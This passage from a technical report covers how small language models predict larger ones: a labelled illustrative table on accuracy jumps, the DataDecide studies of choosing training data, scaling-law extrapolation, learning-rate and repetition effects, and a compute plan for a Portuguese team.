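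| Model (invented) | Average margin on the other questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 25.1 |
| 2 | −2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | −1 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 62.5 |
| 5 | +1 | 88.1 |

The margin improves by the same amount from each model to the next, but accuracy rises by 1.6 points at the first step and by more than 25 at a later one. On ARC-Challenge, the first gain would usually be too small to distinguish from sampling error, so the ability would seem to begin with the third model.

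A score of 25% therefore doesn't show that a small model has learned nothing relevant, or that a slightly larger one will also score 25%. But a steady rise in the probability of the correct answer doesn't guarantee a later jump in accuracy, because the wrong answers may become more probable at the same rate and the gap would then never close. Developers should therefore record the gap in probability between the correct answer and the most probable wrong answer, as well as the probability of the correct answer.

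### Predicting larger models from small ones

A team that can afford only one large training run often uses small models to choose the training text. Magnusson and colleagues tested how well this works with the 1,050 DataDecide models, which Heineman and colleagues also used to test their signal-to-noise ratio. The models come in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with a planned 100 training tokens per parameter. Magnusson and colleagues ranked the 25 text collections by the largest models' average accuracy on the ten OLMES tests, then calculated the decision accuracy of the smaller models.

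Models with 150 million parameters correctly ordered about 80% of the 300 pairs formed from the 25 collections, using roughly 2% of the compute needed for the largest models. More compute generally improved the predictions, but some tests needed much less than others. ARC-Easy gave useful predictions with 100,000 times less compute than the target, while HellaSwag was uninformative below a certain amount of compute.

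Ranking the collections by the probability of the correct answer helped the smallest models most. With it, 0.01% of the target compute was enough to predict the better collection in more than 80% of the pairs on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. The total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, worked about as well. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total reflects how familiar a model is with the subject of the test. If so, a small model can help identify good training text before it can tell right answers from wrong ones. Close to the target size, ordinary accuracy usually predicted better.

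They also tried extrapolating from several sizes. Their main method has two steps, the first predicting the loss L (how badly a model predicts text) from the compute C, and the second predicting accuracy from the loss:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The other letters are constants fitted to the small models. With the same compute, none of the eight versions tested chose text collections better than ranking models of one size. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that if all the small models score near chance on a hard test, their results barely constrain the second curve. Many different curves fit scores that all lie around 25%, and these curves can lead to very different predictions.

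Scores that predict 80% of the pairs correctly may lead to a good choice less than 80% of the time. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) audits the DataDecide models and finds that the scores at each smaller size predicted at most 89% of the pairs correctly. The collection that looked best at a smaller size came within one point of the true best for only 4 of the 13 sizes. Pairwise accuracy counts every pair equally, whereas a developer needs to find the best collection or one nearly as good. For a choice among 25 options, Viola's worst-case bound guarantees nothing unless more than 99.7% of the pairs are right, because a single wrong pair could contain the best option and a far worse one.

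The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model's parameters, also affects how well rankings from small models match those from larger ones. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared rankings from models with about 70 to 125 million parameters to those from larger models. The rank correlation was below 0.75 with standard learning rates, and lower rates improved the agreement on almost every measure.

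A small model's loss can replace its test scores only for some decisions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that when the training text stays the same, a model's abilities depend on its loss alone, so small runs can guide choices about the model's design. When the training text differs, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) warns that loss on general text is a poor guide to test scores.

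Some rankings reverse as models grow, and testing at only one size can't reveal this. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), models with 35 million parameters had a lower loss when trained on 36 repetitions of a small Wikipedia-based collection than on 24, but at 80 million parameters 24 repetitions were better. This matters for languages with little text, because model developers often have to repeat it. Manacá-1B was trained on its corpus about twice, and Tucano2-0.6B was trained on some of its Portuguese text up to three times in a single stage.

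A Portuguese team could check for such reversals without much money. Training a model with 150 million parameters on 15 billion tokens takes about 3% of the compute used for Manacá-1B, so testing four candidate texts with three random seeds each would take a little under 40%. Since Tucano-160m is at chance on ARC-Challenge, the team should compare these models by HellaSwag accuracy and the probability of correct answers. It could then train a model with 300 million parameters on each of the two best texts, using twice as many tokens, which would take another 25% in total. If the two texts ranked in the opposite order, the team would know not to rely on either ranking for its final model.
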